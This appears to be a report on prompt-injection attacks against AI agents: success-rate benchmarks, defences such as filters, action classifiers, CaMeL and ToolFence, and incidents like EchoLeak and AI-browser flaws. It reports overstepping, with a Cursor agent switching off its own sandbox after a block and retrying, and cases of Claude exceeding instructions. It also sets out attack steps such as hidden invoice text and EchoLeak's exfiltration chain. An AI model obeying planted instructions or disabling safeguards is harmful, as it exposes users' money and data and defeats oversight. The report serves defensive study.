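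In OpenAI's internal test, only 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI trained Astra using automated attackers of the GPT-Red type and tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, and a model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. The external figure of 8.5% over 15 attempts is probably a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attackers.

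The choice of test can even reverse how models rank. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal results for all three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, Terra 3.32% and Luna 2.94%, which makes Luna the safest. On the shared benchmark, Luna was by far the least safe of the three, at 43.9% over 15 attempts compared with Sol's 20.0%. The percentages from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the internal test reports an average per attempt and the benchmark reports the chance of a success within 15 attempts. But a deployer choosing between Luna and Sol on security grounds would pick Luna based on the internal test and Sol based on the benchmark.

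### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tested its models in three settings with stronger attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated tool from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser tests, professional testers made 10 attempts per scenario against the model running inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards were filters that inspect incoming text, plus a check on the agent's actions in the browser tests.

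| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, safeguards | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, safeguards | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 0.25% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% (8/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.39% (1/14) | 0.43% (1/14) | 4.30% (15/129) | 0% (0/129) |
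| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% (38/40) | 4.11% (26/40) | 6.21% (9/14) | 3.75% (9/14) | 17.8% (60/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% (7/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 1.46% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% (6/40) | 0.13% (5/40) | 6.04% (7/14) | 3.82% (7/14) | 1.01% (7/129) | 0% (0/129) |
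| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) | 29.7% (71/129) | 0% (0/129) |

Opus 5 resists attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, and Anthropic released the two models about two months apart. Attacks on a firm still running the older model in a browser without safeguards would have been many times more likely to succeed, so figures for the newest model are a poor guide to how well protected customers are if they haven't upgraded.

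How often attacks succeed against a model depends on the setting. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in under 1% of coding attempts but in nearly 30% of browser attempts. Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to hijack in the browser and in coding, but Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in computer use. An invoice agent that opens suppliers' web portals does work closer to the browser tests than to the coding tests, so its deployer should check the browser results first.

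The computer-use column confirms that successful attacks are concentrated in particular scenarios. Opus 5 with thinking faced 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 1 in 13. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 scenarios, and more than 40% of the attempts in those scenarios worked.

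Small differences in the table mean little. With thinking turned off, Opus 5 seems to do slightly worse in computer use with safeguards than without them, but Anthropic points out that the difference is one extra successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

Gray Swan's tool also adapted more in the computer-use tests than in the coding tests. In computer use, it optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In coding, it applied what it had learned from earlier models and never adjusted to Opus 5 itself. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the attack success rates in coding would rise if it did.

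### What zero out of 129 means

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser tests with safeguards on. The Decoder covered the result in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is good, and striking next to the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero.

If Anthropic had drawn 129 browser scenarios at random from a very large pool, finding none that attackers could break within 10 attempts would not rule out, by the usual statistical convention, that they could break up to about 2.3% of the pool, or roughly one scenario in 43. If attackers can break a share *q* of the pool, the chance of finding none in 129 is (1 − *q*)¹²⁹, which is about 5% when *q* = 2.3%. With only 14 scenarios, as in the computer-use tests, a result of zero would leave room for a share of up to 19%.

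Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be a mistake to treat the 1,290 attempts (10 per scenario) as independent trials. Doing so would produce a much lower limit, of about 0.2%.

Even the 2.3% figure assumes that the scenarios were a random sample, and they were not. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never scroll down to the planted text. But the calculation accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios, not for changes in attackers' methods, and no sample of existing attacks can represent the ones thieves will write after studying the safeguards.

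### Tests by outsiders

Developers ran or arranged most of the tests above, and they decide which results to publish. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. Outside testers are therefore the main source of figures for some models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which appeared in late 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to measure how often attacks succeed. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish the results. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. This removes one way for a model to do well without being safer, although the set of attacks is still fixed.

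iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the tracker's best results on prompt injection. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end of the range, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

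The difference between a 2% and a 94% attack success rate matters far more than the 0.2-percentage-point gap between two Gemini models at the top, which is too small to act on. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. An invoice agent built on a cheap open model may be far easier to hijack than a competitor's product that looks identical, and the small firm buying it probably doesn't know which model it uses.

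Gray Swan is only partly independent of AI developers. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But AI developers helped sponsor its 2025 competition and co-wrote the resulting paper, Anthropic uses its attack tool, and Gray Swan built 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is some reassurance that the partnership did not bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

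PromptArmor, a security company, has a separate benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, of attacks on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% figure contradicts this, unless PromptArmor made the claim before the tracker appeared. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to find alarming results. Still, long office tasks are closer to how deployers use agents than most of the scenarios above, and the claim that the most resistant models also fail on them fits the rest of the evidence.

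### From test rates to thefts

An attack with a low success rate can still hijack many agents if enough of them read the same text. If a thief plants an instruction on a web page that 100,000 agents read, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, the expected number of hijacked agents is 200. Anthropic notes that the thief doesn't need to choose a particular victim.

The 200 is an average over many possible attacks, and a thief who had practised on his own copy of the agent would plant one that works more often than average. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Those replays used the same scenario, so the share would be lower among agents doing varied work. But if only 1,000 of the 100,000 agents were similar enough to the thief's copy for the attack to work half the time, he would hijack 500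 of them.

Attacks also carry over between tasks. One template in the competition told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. An attacker who finds a template like this can reuse it with little effort until developers train against it.

Other differences between tests and ordinary use make test results overstate the risk. Every test scenario contains an attack, whereas most emails and web pages do not. Real attackers usually don't know how a deployment works, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. A model that fails within 15 attempts in a test may face only one attempt from a real attacker.

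Model tests cannot measure how many planted instructions a firm's agent will meet. With the bookkeeping firm's earlier costs, and if each planted invoice independently has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, confirming payments to new accounts becomes worthwhile once the firm receives six planted invoices a year. A single planted invoice a year may be enough to justify the confirmations if the thief has already practised on the same agent.

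## Safeguards built around the model

In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 4% of the time against the model alone, and none succeeded after the company added its safeguards. Such safeguards work outside the model, so a vendor or deployer can add them without retraining it. They include filters on incoming text, checks on outgoing actions, user confirmation, limits on what the agent can access, and designs that prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

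The poisoned invoice is hard for most of these safeguards to catch because only the account number is wrong. The office manager did ask the agent to pay this supplier, the agent uses the right payment tool, and $40,000 is the correct amount. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this kind of attack within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker changes a sensitive value, such as the recipient, but not the agent's choice of tool. The variant in which the agent emails a customer's data to a stranger should be easier to stop, because nobody asked for an email.

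### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines each email, web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent runs in auto mode, a detector called a probe scans whatever its tools return. If the probe finds suspicious text, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to the context so that the model will distrust the passage and return to the user's request. Google's filter for the agent in its Chrome browser goes further. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, it checks every page while the model plans its next step, and blocks actions based on content that it classifies as a deliberate attack.

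A good filter should catch the thief's line of white text, since there is no legitimate reason to hide a command in an invoice. It is much less likely to catch a well-written letter saying that the supplier has changed banks, because the text doesn't show whether the claim is true. OpenAI warns that filters usually miss fully developed attacks for this reason. It gives the example of a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and asked for an employee's details to be sent to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time.

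Filters also vary widely in quality. In Anthropic's Claude for Chrome in late 2025, the original filters lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. A deployer therefore learns very little about a product's protection from the fact that it has a filter. Attackers can also spread an injection across several records so that no single one looks suspicious. In Li and colleagues' tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-max, a detector called DataSentinel cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.2% on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office tasks. On a benchmark of attacks spread over long tasks, it cut the rate only from 76.3% to 65.1%.

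### Checks on outgoing actions

Auto mode also has a classifier, a separate language model that checks most of the agent's actions before they run, including shell commands and calls to outside services. Some actions skip this check, such as searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower review with written reasoning.

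On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, the quick step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower review cut this to 0.4%, but the full system also missed more of the actions it should have blocked. It let through 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the quick step alone.

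The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. A hijacked agent therefore can't argue for its action, and text planted in a tool's output never reaches the classifier. If a file tells a coding agent to post the company's passwords to an unfamiliar web address, the classifier can reject the post without seeing the file. It should also block an email that sends customer records to a stranger.

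A classifier built like this might well allow the $40,000 payment. It would receive the manager's request to pay the week's invoices and the agent's call to pay the right amount to some account, but not the invoice itself, so it couldn't check the account number. Anthropic accepts a similar gap. If the user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a legitimate query or invented it. Auto mode's rules do treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. Applying them strictly might block the theft, but it would also block payments for genuine invoices.

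In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, and an instruction like "pay the invoices" is even broader.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts that a classifier of this kind can stop attacks made up of ordinary-looking steps. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the package's tests. The request is routine, but a malicious helper could send out everything it can read. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in small trials in August 2026 using steps that were each reasonable on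 their own.

### Asking the user

A confirmation box would stop the theft only if it showed the account number and the manager compared it with the one she already had. If the box just read "Pay $40,000 to your regular supplier?", she would approve the payment because it looks right.

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness. To test how people handle a harmful request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the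 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of these commands blocked to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a bad approval had no consequences for them, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic was also arguing that auto mode should be the default. In its usage data, however, users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently do read some requests, and a vendor that asks about a few important decisions may get more attention than one that asks about every command.

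In the earlier calculation, which assumed a 2% yearly chance of theft, confirming payments was worth the $450 cost only if the manager caught at least 57% of thefts. If she caught 13.6%, the expected saving would be about $109. The comparison is rough because the $450 allowed two minutes per payment, enough to check an account number, while the testers could approve with a click. The firm needs her to check the account number, but a product that records only her click cannot ensure that she does.

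### Limits on what the agent can reach

Limits on what the agent can do don't depend on anyone recognising an attack, and Willison says he is keener to find practical ways of imposing them after seeing the latest models' results at getting through firewalls. Suppose the payment tool accepts only account numbers on a list that the manager maintains and the agent cannot edit. The thief's account is not on the list, so the payment fails however persuasive the invoice was. A forged letter about a change of banks would have to fool the manager, who can phone the supplier. She does the same work as if she were confirming each new account, but she no longer has to notice that an account is new.

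A fixed list is too rigid for an agent with varied tasks, so Li and colleagues' ToolFence writes new limits for each task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tool, how often the agent may use it, and where each sensitive value must come from. An ordinary program then checks every call against these permissions. If the user asked for one $100 payment to BillPay, the program rejects a $100 payment to anyone else and a second payment to BillPay. In one test, removing the checks on values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

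Checking where a value came from protects an agent only if the source is trustworthy. The poisoned invoice contains both the thief's account number and the real one, so a rule to pay "the account given in the invoice" would allow the theft. The bookkeeping agent's rule would have to refer to the manager's list instead. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, all five unauthorised actions that passed the checks came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

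Chrome's planning model reads web pages and proposes each step. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered web content, and vetoes the action if it does not serve the user's goal. Another component, which also never reads untrusted pages, decides which websites are relevant. In the design Parker describes, the agent may only read some sites, may also click and type on others, and never receives content from the rest. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type.

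Google promotes a use close to the bookkeeping firm's. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) suggests that finance teams have the agent log in to billing websites, then retrieve and reconcile invoices. If the manager also asked it to pay them through her bank's website, the critic would be checking a payment that fits her goal, and the bank would be a permitted site, so only the confirmation could stop the theft. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, while Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before payments and messages. Chrome also checks sites against a fixed list of banking websites, so the manager should at least get a prompt before the agent opens the bank's page, but that prompt comes too early to show her the wrong account number.

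Limiting which sites the agent can use does more to protect the customer's data, since a task about invoices doesn't require access to a thief's website. This protection is incomplete, however. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that, if an injection succeeds, the preconditions for stealing data across sites exist in Chrome with Gemini.

OpenAI's Safe Url is aimed at a less visible leak, in which the web address itself carries the data. If a planted instruction makes the agent open an address on an attacker's website with a customer's name at the end, the attacker can read the name in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites would not be enough to prevent this, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere.

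Safe Url instead compares the exact address with an index of public addresses, which a crawler compiles without access to any user's conversations. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, so the agent may load it. If the address is not there, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user. According to OpenAI's later account, the user may see the information about to be sent. The manager could judge this information because she can recognise a customer's name without understanding web addresses. Safe Url would not stop the $40,000 payment, which goes through the payment tool.

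### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the invoice

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind, applies separation much more strictly. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent into one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL also tracks data, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. For the bookkeeping agent, it would work roughly as follows.

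1. The planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the week's emails, extract the amount and account number from each invoice, and make the payments.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as variables whose contents the planning model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads each invoice and returns the amount and account number.
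4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies, such as a rule that customer data may go only to approved recipients.

The program contains no step that sends email, so the hidden line cannot make this agent email customer records, even if the attack goes undetected. But the line can cause the quarantined model to return the thief's account number, and the program will then send the payment to that account. Only a policy can prevent that, such as one requiring account numbers to come from the manager's list.

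Choi and colleagues measured how much the policies matter when an attacker plants false data. Without a defence, their attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL reduced this to 25.0% with no policies, 23.1% with ordinary policies, and zero with strict policies, which also track the indirect influence of untrusted data. Choi and colleagues add that writing complete policies is much harder in real deployments.

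Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with ToolFence and other defences. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with any of four models. With Qwen3-max, however, the agent using CaMeL completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, about a third fewer than the undefended agent's 66.3%. In a smaller sample, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. On the three other benchmarks, attacks against CaMeL succeeded between 10.4% and 35.2% of the time.

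The same researchers built ToolFence, a rival to CaMeL, and report much better figures for it: 64.3% of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo, no successful attacks, and 10.3 seconds per task. An independent comparison might be less favourable to ToolFence. CaMeL also depends on a model that can write good programs, and stronger models seem to lose less performance when they use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across five models using its own extended version of CaMeL, with only a modest loss for the strongest. CaMeL's 43.1% figure could therefore improve as models do.

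Some loss is likely to remain, because certain tasks require the agent to follow instructions that don't come from the user. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to log in to a website, which then emails a code and says where to enter it. A plan written in advance may leave out such a step. ToolFence lets a separate model approve missing steps during the task. Without this feature, agents under attack completed 35.8% of tasks in one test, fewer than the 40.1% they completed with no defence. Plans for agents that work by looking at a screen have to anticipate even more. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), before any model reads a screenshot, the planner writes branches for what the agent might find.

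CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this text safely as data. The coordinating agent then put its summary into the instructions for the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything it received as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

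The researchers address this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their benchmark, no attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 12.9% without CaMeL. The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. Auto mode faces the same difficulty, because a helper agent receives another agent's instructions as if a user had written them. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when one agent delegates work to another.

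Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. The resemblance is limited because Chrome's planning model does read untrusted pages, and the critic has to catch any bad decisions that result.

### Blocked work, delay and money

The delay that CaMeL adds matters little to a firm that pays its invoices once a week, but it would be intolerable in a conversation with a customer. Auto mode is much lighter. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it may have a small effect on cost and delay. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another route. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to a person.

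Even a low rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a long session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the technology company Gusto included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. It may be. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of 26 actions is

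1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁶ ≈ 10%.

Gusto's figure would therefore be unsurprising even if no agent there had ever attempted anything dangerous. A deployer would have to look at what the classifier blocked to know whether it was worth using.

### Which safeguards are on by default

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the customer chose otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the text the classifier processes. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in then, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default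 for their organizations.

Chrome's critic, site limits and confirmations are part of its agent, and Safe Url is part of ChatGPT. Chrome also has rules against sending out a company's sensitive data, but an organisation has to set them through a separate product, Chrome Enterprise Premium.

A vendor that builds its own agent through the programming interface can't assume it gets any of these safeguards. The interface provides the model, and the vendor supplies the software that runs the tools. Checks on payments, websites and recipients belong in that software. The model's developer may filter some text on its own servers, but it can't know which accounts the bookkeeping firm trusts. OpenAI advises companies that integrate its models to ask what controls a human employee would need in the same position, and to build those.

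The setup of the surrounding software can substantially change the risk, even with the same model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review of actions and 19.03% of the time with full access. The small firm buying an invoice agent would have trouble finding out which of these two setups its vendor's design resembled.

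Only the deployer can choose some limits, such as which suppliers the agent may pay, how much, whom it may email and which records it may open, because they depend on its business. Vorwerck describes three companies that added such limits to auto mode. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health excluded Slack messages and emails from automatic approval. Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a proxy that restricts their permissions. All three have engineers to do this work, and Anthropic chose them as success stories, so they are a poor guide to what a firm with one office manager would do.

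Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. These figures describe individual users rather than firms, and they do not cover limits on payments or recipients, which matter more to the bookkeeping firm. They do suggest that many people will remove a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. Auto mode suspends users' broadest standing permissions while it is running, but these apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

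## Failures found in agent products on the market

Researchers have hijacked agent products from most of the large vendors, but there is far less evidence of criminals doing the same. The evidence takes three forms. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack works on a product as sold, usually against the researcher's own accounts. Malicious text planted where strangers' agents will read it shows that somebody has tried an attack, but not whether any agent obeyed. A documented loss identifies a victim and the amount lost.

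There have been many demonstrations of attacks on agent products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four in about ten days of July 2026. Text planted on the web to manipulate agents is common enough for security companies to measure, though most of it is crude. Documented losses are rare, and the clearest is a theft of about $200,000 in cryptocurrency, most of which was reportedly returned.

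### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak. The CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, records it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

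1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter does not flag it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches her mail and files, and retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. Following the planted text, Copilot writes an answer that includes a web address with confidential data at the end. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from answers but missed a format in which the address stands apart from the linked text.
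4. The answer presents the address as the location of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
5. The program loads images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses on request. The attack goes through that service, and the data reaches the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click anything, but she does have to use Copilot. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the most she might notice is a broken image. Microsoft had a filter, a check on links and a list of approved sites, and the attack got past all three. The list failed because an approved site passed the request on, a weakness OpenAI warns of.

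Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft partly fixed it in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

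Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a product companies were using. They know of no victims, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Customers have to rely on Microsoft's statement, though Microsoft was better placed than they were to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

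EchoLeak had a predecessor, a February 2024 attack on the same product that is described in *Trust No AI* (2024). A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data was sent only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but six months later Aim had EchoLeak, which needed no click. Microsoft could block each route by which data left Copilot, but the model still followed instructions in emails from strangers.

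### AI browsers

An ordinary browser follows the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 and stops a page from one website from reading or changing a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other, as an advertisement often is. The bookkeeping firm's office manager can therefore have her bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another without the malicious site reading the bank's page. But an agent that reads and clicks on her behalf can carry data between them.

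Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined how seven AI browsers handle this, in a paper they presented in April 2026. They ran the tests in late January and early February, using harmless websites they built on two domains. They asked each agent to summarise pages, enter text and report what a user had typed, and recorded what it did.

| Browser agent | Read embedded content from another site | Read passwords displayed as dots | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
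|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
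| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. A malicious page took content from another site embedded in it, and in a second version the embedded part, which could be an advertisement, took content from the page around it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents the access needed for such a theft, but the researchers had no working injection for them and did not set out to develop a sophisticated one. For those three products, the study therefore shows that the barrier between websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection, which varied widely in the laboratory tests of browsing.

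A "No" in the table can mean either that an agent is unable to do something or that it refused to. Firefox's agent receives only the text of the outer page, so no injection can make it read an embedded frame. Claude for Chrome refused the page's instruction because of its training, and a better-written instruction might succeed. That would be especially serious because Claude for Chrome can run its own code inside any page. Microsoft funded part of the work through gifts, and the paper found its browser, Edge, to be one of the more restricted. But the paper also reports that Edge's agent was the only one that read tabs from other sites without asking.

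Several agents in the paper mixed up what they remembered from different websites, which creates a risk even without injection. If a phishing page gives a false phone number for the user's bank, the agent might recognise the page as fraudulent but later repeat the number when the user asks for it. The researchers tested only the mixing, using invented facts about a person called Alice. Still, an office manager who asks her browser for a supplier's number to check a change of bank details could be given the thief's number instead.

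Other researchers have since found similar problems. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such violations and found that they occurred frequently, even without an attacker. Callahan reports for the news site Forkast that in August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack in which hidden instructions on a web page hijacked Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. That would supply the working injections that the Washington study lacked. Edge's inclusion is surprising because its agent could not act on pages in February, though it may have gained abilities since then.

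The Washington researchers gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied in detail. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete injection attack, and the University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. OpenAI's reason seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of a full proof of concept on Atlas, possibly because the user's own request told the agent to do what the page said when the researchers tested whether agents obey a page. A vendor that receives many reports needs some threshold for acting on them, but requiring a complete attack leaves dangerous access in place until somebody finds a way to exploit it.

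### Browsers inside coding assistants

Coding assistants now include browsers that let the agent preview a website while a developer is building it. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported ways to break out of these browsers in five products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes three kinds of attack.

- In OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, the developer opens a malicious project that looks like a dull financial report. She asks the assistant to set it up, and it offers her a link to a page in the project. Once she clicks, the page can read files anywhere on her computer and send out her passwords and keys.
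- In Cursor, a web page hides a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asks to run the command, and one keypress approves it. In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the attempt. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack depends on the model and does not always work.
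- In GitHub Copilot, a page could put a false address in the address bar, so that a fake login form appeared to belong to GitHub.

Only the Cursor attack is clearly a prompt injection. The others exploit flaws closer to ordinary programming errors. In the first group, for example, VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to its project folder but did not confine background scripts the page could start. Codex did not confine the page at all. The agent still makes these attacks more likely to work, because a developer who would not click a stranger's link may well click one her own assistant offers.

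Cursor and GitHub fixed their products in October. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October. Help Net Security lists only those two as still vulnerable, which implies that Anthropic has fixed the flaw in Claude Desktop.

### Reports declined over a trust prompt

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports on the file-reading attack. They cited Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks the developer whether she trusts a project folder before the tool works in it. A sensible argument for this is that a developer who trusts a project will usually run its programs, and a malicious program can read her files without any flaw in a browser. On this view, the security decision is whether to trust the folder, and the vendor is not at fault for what the folder's contents do afterwards.

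The argument assumes that developers can realistically refuse. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that the assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), which covers research by the security company Adversa AI, reports that the prompts do little to make people stop and think. In all four tools Adversa tested, the default answer was to trust the folder. Accepting can immediately start helper programs specified in the project's files, with all of the developer's permissions, before the model has done any work.

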